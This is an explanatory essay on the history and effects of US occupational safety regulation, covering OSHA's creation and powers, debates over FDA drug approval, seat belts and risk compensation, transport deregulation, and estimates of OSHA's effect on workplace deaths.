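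The usual explanation for the rise in factory injuries is the long boom of the 1960s. Orders grew faster than employers could hire, so people and machines worked harder, and the recruits were young and inexperienced. The Christian Science Monitor's *On-job safety improves as economy falters* (1980) argues on these grounds that the rise was probably not a good reason for creating OSHA. Leeth cites a 1976 study by the economist Robert Smith, who linked injuries to overtime, new hiring and how close plants were to full capacity. The injury rate was also high in 1945 and fell after the wartime boom, which fits this explanation.

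Leeth suggests that workers may also have filed more injury claims. Some states made compensation more generous in the late 1960s, and a worker with a sore back is more likely to stay at home if he loses less pay. His evidence is that the death rate did not rise with the injury rate. But he writes that inflation reduced the real value of benefits in the 1960s, so this explanation fits only the last years of the decade.

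Fairris (1998), in *Institutional Change in Shopfloor Governance and the Trajectory of Postwar Injury Rates*, attributes the rise in injury rates to changes in the late 1950s that left workers with less power over conditions on the factory floor. He argues that economic growth, a changing workforce and new technology cannot account for it.

The disagreement affects how much credit OSHA deserves for what happened to injuries after 1970. If the boom caused the rise, injuries would have fallen on their own when it ended. If Fairris is right, they might have stayed high until workers regained some influence or someone else intervened.

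The available data could not settle the question, because the country had no comprehensive injury survey until the 1970 Act required one. The first survey, for 1972, found 10.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers (Brown 2020, *Nearly 50 years of occupational safety and health data*). That survey also counted cases that needed medical treatment but no time off, so its figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

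The accident figures also left out disease. The government estimated in 1972 that occupational disease killed 100,000 workers a year, about seven times as many as accidents did. The estimate is very uncertain, since an illness can appear 30 years after the exposure that caused it. The delay also makes it harder to hold employers liable, because by then a worker may have had several employers and be unable to prove which one made him ill.

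### From the uranium mines to the Johnson bill

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, found dangerously high radiation in American uranium mines. It began a long health study of the miners with the Public Health Service. Several agencies had some authority over the mines, but none had clear responsibility, and there was very little enforcement. By 1967 almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer, and experts expected up to a thousand more deaths. On May 4 that year a federal council deadlocked over a radiation limit. The next day the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, imposed one under the Walsh-Healey Act without a hearing.

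At the time, the Labor Department and the health department were competing to run a national safety programme. The White House budget office chose the Labor Department's plan. According to that department's history, Secretary Wirtz's move was decisive.

In January 1968 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to let the Secretary of Labor write and enforce safety rules for 50 million workers. Historians disagree about why he took up the issue. MacLaury (1998), in *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines*, credits the Johnson administration's progressive outlook. Donnelly credits pressure from ordinary workers at a time when Johnson needed their votes. In 1965, for example, more than 17,000 miners walked out after a company fired five West Virginia miners who had refused work they thought unsafe. Donnelly makes a good case that neither the press nor union leaders started the campaign. The *New York Times*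 ran seven articles on worker safety in 1967 and 53 in 1968, when the bill was already before Congress. Only 21 of 450 major union contracts in 1963–64 provided for unions and managers to work together on safety. His case that strikes pushed Johnson to act is weaker, since safety was the recorded cause of at most 1.6% of strikes in any year of the decade.

*Liberalism at Work*, a history of OSHA, gives more credit to three union staff members in Washington who turned scattered protests into a demand for a federal law. Their main ally was I. W. Abel, president of the Steelworkers. After a little-known challenger won more than 40% of the vote against him in 1968, Abel used safety to win back his members.

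Unions supported Johnson's bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that the bill would take over the states' proper role. In March the Labor Department published a booklet of gory photographs called *On the Job Slaughter*. Industry found out that many of the pictures were 20 to 30 years old and accused the department of deception. Johnson then decided not to run for re-election, and the bill never came to a vote.

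### Coal, Nixon and the compromise

Later in 1968 a coal mine exploded at Farmington, West Virginia. The following year 43,000 miners shut the state's mines for three weeks to demand compensation for black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Their union's leaders opposed the campaign at first. Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act later that year. Coal mines have had their own federal safety law ever since, and the 1970 Act does not apply where another federal agency already regulates working conditions.

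By then business accepted that some general law was inevitable, and the dispute was over who would control it. President Richard Nixon's bill of August 1969 gave the main powers to an independent five-member board. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers supported the bill, but unions wanted the Labor Department in charge. Critics also objected that the bill penalised only wilful, flagrant violators, so an employer could ignore the rules without penalty until an inspector came.

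In the Senate, Nixon's version fell two votes short. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed that the Labor Department write and enforce the rules while a separate commission heard employers' appeals. Both the administration and Senate Democrats accepted this. The House passed a bill closer to Nixon's, but the committee that reconciled the two adopted the Senate version almost unchanged. It did remove the Labor Secretary's power to close a plant when workers were in imminent danger, so under the final Act the Secretary has to ask a federal court to do so. Nixon signed the Act on December 29, 1970.

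| Task | Johnson bill, 1968 | Nixon bill, 1969 | Act of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Labor Department | Five-member board | Labor Department |
| Inspecting | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Enforcing | Labor Department | Five-member board | Labor Department, with appeals to a separate commission |
| Research | Health department | Health department | New institute under the health department |

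### How the Act works

The text of the law, in OSHA's *OSH Act of 1970* (1970), gives employers two duties. One, the general duty clause, is to keep the workplace clear of "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring workers, or probably will. It applies to dangers that no specific rule covers, such as those of a new machine. The word "recognized" limits the duty, since an employer can hardly be at fault for a danger that nobody has identified. Johnson's bill had no such limit and simply required that workplaces be safe and healthful.

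The other duty is to obey OSHA's standards. Workers must obey them too, but the Act sets no fine for a worker who doesn't.

To write a new standard, OSHA publishes a proposal and gives the public 30 days to comment. It holds a hearing if someone objects and requests one. Opponents can challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court within 60 days. For toxic substances, OSHA must set the limit that best ensures, as far as feasible, that no worker suffers serious harm even after a working lifetime of exposure. In an emergency, it can impose a temporary standard at once but must replace it with a permanent one within six months.

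An employer can ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from a standard. The employer must show that its own method protects workers equally well. This gives a firm with better technology a way around an outdated rule, though it has to apply first.

Inspectors can enter a workplace without warning, and anyone who tips off the employer without authority commits a crime. A worker can request an inspection in writing and keep his name from the employer, who may not punish him for asking. If the inspector finds a violation, OSHA issues a citation with a deadline for fixing it and usually proposes a fine. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the body that came out of Javits's compromise. If he loses there, he can go to a federal appeals court. He doesn't have to fix the hazard while a good-faith challenge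 is pending.

According to Leeth, the original maximum fines were $1,000 for a serious violation and $10,000 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer who missed the deadline for fixing a hazard could be fined up to $1,000 a day. A wilful violation that killed a worker could bring six months in prison.

These fines put little pressure on an employer before an inspection. Suppose inspectors visited one workplace in fifty each year. The owner in the earlier saw example would face an expected fine of at most $20 a year for having no guard, so he would not spend $1,000 to avoid it. Once OSHA had cited him, the daily fine would make installing the guard much cheaper than going without it.

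The Act also left workers' compensation and employers' existing liability unchanged, so the new safety rules operated alongside liability. This is broadly the combination that works best in Shavell's model.

A state can run its own programme if OSHA approves its plan. The state's standards must be at least as effective as the federal ones, and it must have enough money and qualified staff. OSHA can keep enforcing its own rules there for at least three years, and can withdraw approval if the state falls short. By 2012, 27 states and other jurisdictions had plans, five of them only for public employees. The arrangement kept a role for the states, as business had wanted, but the federal minimum made it harder for them to attract industry with weak rules.

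The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies the causes of work injuries and diseases and how to prevent them. It can recommend standards, but only the Labor Department can issue them.

### Voluntary standards become law

OSHA opened in April 1971 with no standards of its own. Inspectors began work in May using only the general duty clause, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*. To fill the gap, Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to turn existing consensus standards into law within two years, without the usual comments and hearings. He could leave out any that would not make workers safer. OSHA adopted them all at once and word for word, and they took effect in August 1971.

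The U.S. Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, a history of OSHA's first years, traces the agency's lasting reputation as a "nit picker" to the decision to make trade groups' advisory standards mandatory. Some details of the standards had little to do with safety, such as a 1920s requirement that toilet seats have a split front. Industry had praised the standards while they were voluntary.

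Most large companies tolerated OSHA because they already knew the standards and usually had safety departments. Many small firms had never heard of the standards. In the spring of 1972 small businessmen, led by a group in Wyoming, flooded Congress with complaints about inspectors, and members introduced more than 80 bills to limit OSHA's powers. The agency dismissed the worst stories, such as the closing of a public school, as rumours. Congress voted twice that year to exempt small firms, but Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained the exemptions. The episode fits Peltzman's point that rules tend to favour large firms.

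In 1977, OSHA was still sorting through more than a thousand consensus standards, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. Eula Bingham, then head of the agency, ordered inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health.

OSHA's other early mistake was to rely on the states. It expected most of them to run their own programmes and so hired few inspectors, but fewer states took part than it had hoped. That left a small staff to enforce the new rules in about five million workplaces.

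## The argument that fewer rules make technology safer, and its early tests

While OSHA was sorting through its first standards in the 1970s, several American scholars argued that safety rules can cause deaths in four ways. A rule may delay a safer product, or it may make people feel protected, so that they take more risks. A rule that demands proof of safety in advance may stop the experiments that show people what is dangerous. Rules also cost money that people could have spent on things that keep them healthy.

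Between 1978 and 1980, Congress removed most price and route controls on airlines and trucking companies, and many of those on railroads. All three industries have since featured in the argument about whether fewer rules make technology safer.

### Drugs that arrive late

A 1938 law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to reject the drug. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and let the FDA control how companies tested drugs on people. According to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the amendments would probably have failed without the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the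 old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments.

Critics of the amendments point out that the FDA can make two mistakes: approving a harmful drug, or delaying a good one while patients who need it die. They argue that the agency has more reason to be slow than quick, because the victims of a harmful drug get publicity, while the people a delayed drug would have saved usually can't be identified. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay by such critics, the FDA does more harm than good.

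Peltzman's study was the first serious attempt to weigh the costs of the amendments against their benefits. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he used data from 1948–62 to relate the number of new drugs each year to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. This relationship predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced.

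The prediction rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman thought market conditions explained that drop and would have reversed it. A comparison with Britain partly supports him. In 1960–61 Americans got 1.13 new drugs for every one introduced in Britain, and in 1966–71 they got 0.52. If the American number had kept pace with the British one, it would have been about twice as high, whereas Peltzman's model implies about three times. Some of the drop may therefore have had causes that also affected Britain. Peltzman replied that the American law also discouraged British firms, which sold many of their drugs in the United States.

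Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman checked whether they were, using evaluations by the AMA's drug council. He classed 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 as unproven or as no better value than a cheaper drug, and nine of the 94 from 1964–70. The share of poor drugs fell from 20% to about 10%, though he put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 7%. Expert committees that listed drugs for welfare patients in Illinois and California were no more likely to choose drugs introduced after 1962 than older ones.

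He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million from weaker competition. On pessimistic assumptions about doctors' prescribing, the amendments saved $100–150 million that patients would have wasted on poor drugs. Peltzman thought this saving should be more than halved, because sales of poor drugs soon fell anyway. He concluded that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

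These sums measure money rather than lives, and the paper leaves drug safety to a longer study. The paper also values a drug by what buyers would pay for it and treats steady sales as a sign that it worked. Sales are a weak test in medicine, where the information gap is wide and patients kept paying doctors to bleed them for centuries. The National Academy of Sciences was still reviewing the effectiveness of the pre-1962 drugs when Peltzman wrote.

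The study also compares one set of rules with a stricter one. Companies had to prove safety both before and after 1962, so the drop in new drugs shows the effect of the efficacy requirement and the tighter control of testing. It provides little evidence about a market with no approval. The FDA's critics also point to off-label prescribing, in which doctors give an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, but those drugs have already passed the safety test.

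The evidence that delaying drugs can kill people is stronger than the evidence against requiring approval at all. *Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* reports that by 1976 the average drug took most of a decade to develop, up from a couple of years before the amendments. In the 1980s people with AIDS, who would probably die before the tests finished, campaigned for faster access. The FDA eventually let them have drugs that had completed only the first phase of human trials, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. For both the AIDS drugs and the vaccines, the FDA sped up or loosened its approval process without abolishing it.

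### Drivers who feel protected

The first federal car safety rules, in 1966, required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded in *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced deaths.

Peltzman's explanation was risk compensation. A driver balances the time he saves by speeding against the chance of being hurt. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, so he can drive faster at the same risk. The coal miners who took more chances once workers' compensation covered their injuries were responding to a similar change. If the devices alone would cut deaths by a sixth, drivers would need to crash 20% more often to cancel the gain. Pedestrians get no protection from a driver's belt, so faster driving should kill more of them. Peltzman reported this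 pattern, with fewer deaths among people in cars, more among pedestrians, and more nonfatal accidents.

Later researchers could not reproduce Peltzman's result. According to *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, he had used the wrong fatality rates, and once the model allowed for motorcycles as well as cars, regulation did reduce deaths and pedestrians were no worse off. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some risk compensation, but the protection from the devices seemed to "swamp" it. Peltzman later called his own paper "a primitive piece of work" in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still defends the theory and says the open question is how large the response is in each case.

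State laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because states passed them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared the states from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths, as earlier researchers had done, makes belts look as if they cause deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this by using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

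They found that each percentage point increase in belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, or 4–8% of all road deaths. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so even a 10% increase that the study missed would have added only 500 deaths, far fewer than the belts prevented.

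The government's estimate for the same increase in belt use was 5,536 lives, about two to four times as many. Risk compensation could explain part of the difference, since belted drivers may crash more often into trees or each other. Complete compensation is much less plausible. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40–50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes, so a belted driver would have to crash nearly twice as often to face the same risk of death as an unbelted one.

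Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5–9%. Laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else had a smaller and less certain effect. The main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. A few alternative estimates did show an increase, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so some small risk compensation remains possible.

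Even Peltzman's original result would not show that fewer rules make driving safer. If risk compensation cancelled the whole benefit of the rules, repealing them would leave the total number of deaths unchanged, but more drivers and fewer pedestrians would die.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly against regulating in advance. Nobody can foresee every danger of a new technology, he argued, so people learn by using it, having accidents and fixing the causes. *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes requiring proof of safety first as "trial without error". Such a requirement also keeps older and possibly more dangerous technology in use. Wildavsky therefore thought that societies should usually rely on resilience, the ability to recover from a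 mistake and do better, rather than on anticipation. His wide-ranging evidence included how human bodies, plants and insects cope with danger.

The history of railroad brakes fits part of this theory. Westinghouse improved his air brake after trials exposed its faults, but it took a federal law to get the better version onto nearly every freight car.

Learning from mistakes works only when people can see a mistake and trace its cause. Occupational diseases such as the uranium miners' lung cancer appear so late that thousands more workers may already have had the same exposure.

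Some mistakes are also too large to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, yet there is an 82% chance that the plants will go 20 years without a disaster and their record will look perfect. Wildavsky accepted that societies should sometimes act in advance to prevent large-scale harm. In an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that people need to anticipate dangers when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe they could not recover from.

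Prior approval can also be a way of organising trial and error. The FDA's rules make companies first test a drug on a limited number of people, so that a drug as harmful as thalidomide would injure far fewer. Patients outside the trial must wait for the drug. How long they should wait depends on how severe the undiscovered harm could be and how urgently they need the drug, which is why the case for faster access was so strong for people with AIDS.

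### Rules that make people poorer

Wildavsky also argued that "wealthier is healthier". Richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. An expensive rule leaves people with less to spend on these things, so it may cause deaths that nobody connects with it. He proposed that a rule should have to prevent more deaths than it causes in this way. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, says that many of America's more expensive rules fail this test.

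Whether a rule causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how much lost income leads to one death. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and prevents ten deaths. If one person dies for every $10 million of lost income, the rule causes 20 deaths and does more harm than good. If one person dies for every $50 million, it causes four and is worth having.

That figure is hard to estimate. Rich people live longer, but this is partly because healthy people can earn more, so the link between income and health overstates how much money improves health. Some of the cost of a rule also becomes someone else's income, such as the wages of people who make machine guards. And growth can be dangerous in the short run, since industrial injuries rose in the booms of 1907 and the 1960s.

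Car safety rules pass the test easily by the government's figures. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that the rules prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019 and cost roughly $1 trillion. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented, without counting the 49 million injuries prevented. The agency was judging its own rules, and carmakers would have fitted some of the devices without them. But the cost of those devices would then not count against the rules either, so the cost per death prevented would be much the same. Wildavsky's argument is therefore a reason to check the cost of each rule, and it counts most against expensive rules that prevent few deaths.

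### Economic and safety deregulation

The airline, trucking and railroad laws of 1978–1980 were economic deregulation. They freed companies to set prices, choose routes and enter new markets, but left the safety rules in place. In airlines, Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers over fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft and pilots. The effects of these laws can therefore help show whether competition makes companies skimp on safety or whether price controls had been making them less safe, but not what happens when a government removes its safety rules.

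Safety deregulation has been rarer. Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon each repealed a seat belt law in the late 1980s, but all four reinstated it within two years, too soon to measure an effect of around 5%. A 1994 law limited lawsuits against makers of small aircraft but did not change the safety rules.

### Airlines after 1978

Most of the risk in flying comes near the ground. Cruising takes up 57% of flying time but accounts for 6% of deaths, according to *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012). Deaths per mile therefore make airlines that fly long distances look safer than they are, so researchers usually count accidents per departure or deaths per passenger boarding. The rates below come from Oster, from *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* (Bylow and Savage, 1991), and from a study by Barnett and Higgins reviewed in *Fear of Flying*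 (Rose, 1991). Established airlines are those that already flew scheduled routes between states in 1978.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 6.5 (1968–78) | 3.5 (1979–89) |
| Established airlines: fatal accidents per million departures | 0.46 (1970–78) | 0.22 (1979–85) |
| Established airlines: passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.42 (1970–78) | 0.30 (1979–85) |
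| Passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) |

Flying became much safer after airlines were deregulated in 1978, but it had already been getting safer for decades. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend in accident rates and found that the rates after 1978 followed it closely, so deregulation did not noticeably slow or speed up the improvement. Critics of OSHA use the same kind of trend argument to say that the agency achieved little, and by that reasoning deregulation does not deserve credit for safer flying.

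Rose also looked for signs that competition was making airlines cut corners. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents overall. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines sent them to the workshop less often after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

Two findings were less reassuring. Barnett and Higgins calculated that the risk of death on 19 new jet airlines was 1 in 870,000 flights, about 14 times the risk on established ones. This estimate was based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, so it could easily have been very different. Rose's own research on 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, for example from 5% to 10%, its fatal accident rate was over 15% lower the next year. The link was strongest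 for small and medium-sized airlines. Competition that pushes those airlines close to bankruptcy could therefore make them more dangerous, even if the industry as a whole keeps getting safer.

At a 1987 conference at Northwestern University, summarised by Moses and Savage (1988) in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, experts debated how the airline and trucking laws had affected safety. Some argued that airlines had built up a margin of safety by exceeding the FAA's requirements and were now using it up. Rose noted that accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, which would fit this worry. Twenty-five years after the conference, Oster reported that every part of the industry had become safer, mainly because of better equipment and pilot training.

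Deregulation also let the established airlines stop serving small towns, where small "commuter" airlines with worse safety records took over. At the same time, for reasons unrelated to deregulation, the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines on maintenance, crew training and pilot qualifications. Oster's figures allow a rough test of the tighter rules, because the 20 largest commuter airlines already met them.

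| Commuter airlines by size | Deaths per million boardings, 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | −3% |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | −63% |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | −69% |

Deaths fell by about two-thirds at the airlines that had to change and hardly at all at those that did not. This suggests that a safety rule helped, in an industry that people often cite as a success for deregulation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the smallest airlines carried so few passengers that a handful of crashes could change their death rate, and other things changed in 1978 too.

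The biggest gain in safety may have been on the roads. Driving killed almost 50 times as many people per passenger-mile as flying. Bylow and Savage estimated that deregulation cut air fares by 8.6% and raised the number of flights by 6.7%, and that people drove 2.2% less between cities as a result. After adjusting for airline passengers being safer drivers than average, they estimated that this prevented 200–300 road deaths a year, two to three times the number of people who died in commercial aviation over the same period.

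An earlier study by McKenzie and Warner put the figure at 1,700 a year. Rose thought it implausible, because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. Even Bylow and Savage's smaller estimate depends on a model with only 24 years of data, and the change in the number of flights was not statistically significant. Still, the mechanism is simple. Price controls had kept people in cars, so there is a real case that economic deregulation saved lives.

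### Trucks after 1980

The evidence on trucking is more limited. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 ended most controls on rates and entry, and the number of trucking companies grew rapidly, according to Freund's *What a Difference a Quarter Century Makes*. Accidents involving heavy trucks became more common in the early 1980s. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* describes the resulting fear that firms were cutting safety spending to stay competitive. Federal safety rules for trucks, which date from a 1935 law, remained in force.

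A count of accidents can mislead because cheaper freight puts more trucks on the road. In *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, Traynor and McCarthy (1991) considered three effects of deregulation. Lower rates may leave firms with less money for safety, but deregulation also removed restrictions on truck routes and changed how far each firm drove. They estimated that the combined effect did not make the roads more dangerous and may have made them safer.

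### Railroads and the money for track

Railroads are the strongest example for the claim that regulation caused accidents. The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled their rates since the late nineteenth century and made it hard for them to close unprofitable lines. When trucks took much of their business, the railroads could not adapt. Several went bankrupt in the 1970s (Schmalensee and Wilson, *The Staggers Act at 35*, 2016), and many others came close. The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates and abandon or sell unprofitable lines.

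Poor railroads put off maintenance. Suppose a worn stretch of track costs $1 million to replace and causes $200,000 a year in derailment damage. Replacing it would pay for itself in five years, but a railroad near bankruptcy can't borrow the million, so the trains keep derailing. Once railroads could earn a profit, they invested in track and equipment. They also ran more unit trains, which carry one cargo to its destination without being broken up. Workers therefore spent less time moving cars between trains, which had always been one of the most dangerous railroad jobs.

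Accidents on the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although trains covered twice the distance, so the accident rate per mile fell by more than 90%. Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin attributed about 89% of the fall in the rate to the Staggers Act, in a study summarised in the Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*. Federal safety rules for railroads quadrupled after 1975, but Ellig and McLaughlin estimated that the new rules did little after 1980. They think safety rules before then partly made up for the railroads' weak finances.

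The 89% figure is less certain than it looks. Ellig and McLaughlin measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the federal rulebook, so a requirement to file a form counts as much as a requirement to inspect track. The Staggers Act applied to all the major railroads at once, so, as with OSHA, there is no comparison group, and any other lasting improvement after 1980 could be mistaken for an effect of the act. Accident rates had also been falling throughout the twentieth century, according to Savage, who co-wrote the study on road deaths. And the major railroads sold off many of their weaker lines, so the figures exclude any later accidents on those lines under smaller owners.

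The mechanism is still convincing, because a railroad bears much of the cost of its own accidents. A derailment wrecks its own track and trains, and since 1908 its injured workers have been able to sue it without facing most of the old legal defences. Price controls left railroads without the money to act on that incentive, and the Staggers Act let them earn it again. Freeing prices would do less for safety in an industry whose accidents mainly hurt outsiders who cannot recover their losses from it.

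## What OSHA did to injuries and deaths, 1971–2026

In 1970 injuries at work killed an estimated 14,000 Americans, about 38 a day, from a workforce of 83 million, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Government regulations save lives on the job*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 deaths in 2024, about 14 a day, from a workforce nearly twice as large. Both supporters and critics of OSHA use these figures, though many still give the 2022 figure of 15 a day.

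The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, claims that the 1970 Act has saved more than 735,000 workers' lives (El Semanario, 2026). That is close to the total one gets by assuming that, without the Act, the death rate would have stayed at its 1970 level for the next half-century. On that assumption, the Act saved about 22,000 people in 2024 alone. But the rate had been falling since at least 1933, so many of them would have lived anyway.

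### Extending the earlier trend

A fairer test of OSHA's effect assumes that death rates would have kept falling at their earlier pace without it. Leeth uses the National Safety Council's figures, which fell from 37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970. He calculates a fall of 2.2% a year, but he counts 33 years between those dates instead of 37. Over 37 years, the compound rate is about 1.9% a year.

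The table extends that trend and compares it with the actual rate. All figures are deaths per 100,000 workers.

| Year | Trend from 1933–70 | Trend adjusted for the new count | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18 | – | 18 |
| 1992 | 11.7 | – | 8 |
| 1993 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 2010 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The adjustment accounts for a change in source. The Council had estimated deaths from a sample of workplaces. In 1992 the Bureau began a full census, using death certificates, medical examiners' reports and compensation records, and the Council then stopped making its own estimates. In Leeth's figures the rate drops from 8 to 5 in the year the source changes, so the adjusted column multiplies the trend by five-eighths.

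By 1992, the death rate was about a third below the trend, according to the Council's own count. This is the best evidence for OSHA in the national figures, but most of the gap opened after 1980, when OSHA had already existed for nine years.

Without the adjustment, the 2024 rate is about half of what the trend predicts, a difference of about 4,600 lives a year. The adjustment reduces that difference to about 1,000 lives a year, but this estimate is uncertain because Leeth's 8 and 5 are rounded. Depending on the true values, the adjusted trend for 2024 could be between 3.3 and 4.6, so the gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 2,000 lives a year.

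The rate has also nearly stopped falling. It was 3.4 in 2015, 3.7 in 2022 and 3.3 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends*, which leaves out homicides and suicides, gives 2.9 for 2024, the same as in 2013.

The comparison also depends on which earlier trend is extended. The death rate fell by only about 1.4% a year in the 1960s, and extending that slower fall gives a rate of 13 for 1992, which makes OSHA look better. In a 1994 study that Leeth reviews, Butler tested whether the Council's rate fell faster after 1970 than before. He found no reliable change, with or without allowing for other influences, and most of his estimates pointed to a slightly slower fall. A single national series with one turning point provides only weak evidence for or against an effect of OSHA.

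### Jobs, causes of death and missing injuries

Loomis and colleagues found that the move of jobs from factories to offices and shops accounted for only about a sixth of the fall in workplace deaths between 1980 and 1996. Critics of OSHA often credit this move for the fall, but it has been under way since at least the 1940s, so the trend before OSHA already includes some of its effect.

A bigger difficulty is that OSHA's inspectors can do little about most of the deaths that remain. In 2024 transport accidents caused 38% of deaths at work, violence 14% and overdoses 8%. The self-employed, whom the Act does not cover, made up 18% of the dead. If OSHA halved deaths from every cause except transport, violence and overdoses, the national rate would fall by only about a fifth. The national rate could therefore hide a real success or failure in factories.

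Figures for nonfatal injuries are less reliable than figures for deaths, because employers report them. Leeth notes that the injury rate rose and fell with the economy until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. He adds that sceptics of OSHA think the timing of the decline had little to do with changes in enforcement, although Congress raised the maximum fines sevenfold in 1990 and inspections rose from about 60,000 to over 80,000 a year soon afterwards. Some of the decline may reflect under-reporting. From 1981 to 1988, OSHA inspectors first checked a firm's injury log and left if its rate was below the manufacturing average. Ruser and Smith estimated that this led firms to under-report injuries by 5–14%. The AFL-CIO thinks the true number of work injuries and illnesses is between 5 million and 7.5 million a year, two to three times the official count, according to Georgetown University's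 *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Deaths are much harder to hide, so the debate over OSHA's effect usually focuses on them.

### The case that OSHA did little

Thomas Kniesner and Leeth argued against the agency in their 1995 article *Abolishing OSHA*, partly by estimating what a firm could expect to pay for ignoring the rules. At the end of the 1970s, a typical firm had less than a 1% chance of an inspection in a given year. Inspectors issued about two citations per visit, and the average penalty was at most $200. The expected penalty was therefore about $4 a year (0.01 × 2 × $200).

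Fines are larger now and inspections rarer. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* gives an average federal penalty of $4,678 for a serious violation in 2025, and a median of $16,550 when a worker died. There is one inspector for every 93,877 workers, compared with one for every 54,952 in 1991. The AFL-CIO estimates that inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace once. At that rate, the owner in the earlier saw example would face an expected fine of about $24 a year for having no guard. His real odds of inspection would be higher, because OSHA sends inspectors to dangerous industries and after complaints, but they would have to be about forty times higher for the expected fine alone to justify a $1,000 guard.

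Early inspectors also spent much of their time on minor matters. In 1976 they made over 90,000 inspections and found a serious hazard in only 7% of them.

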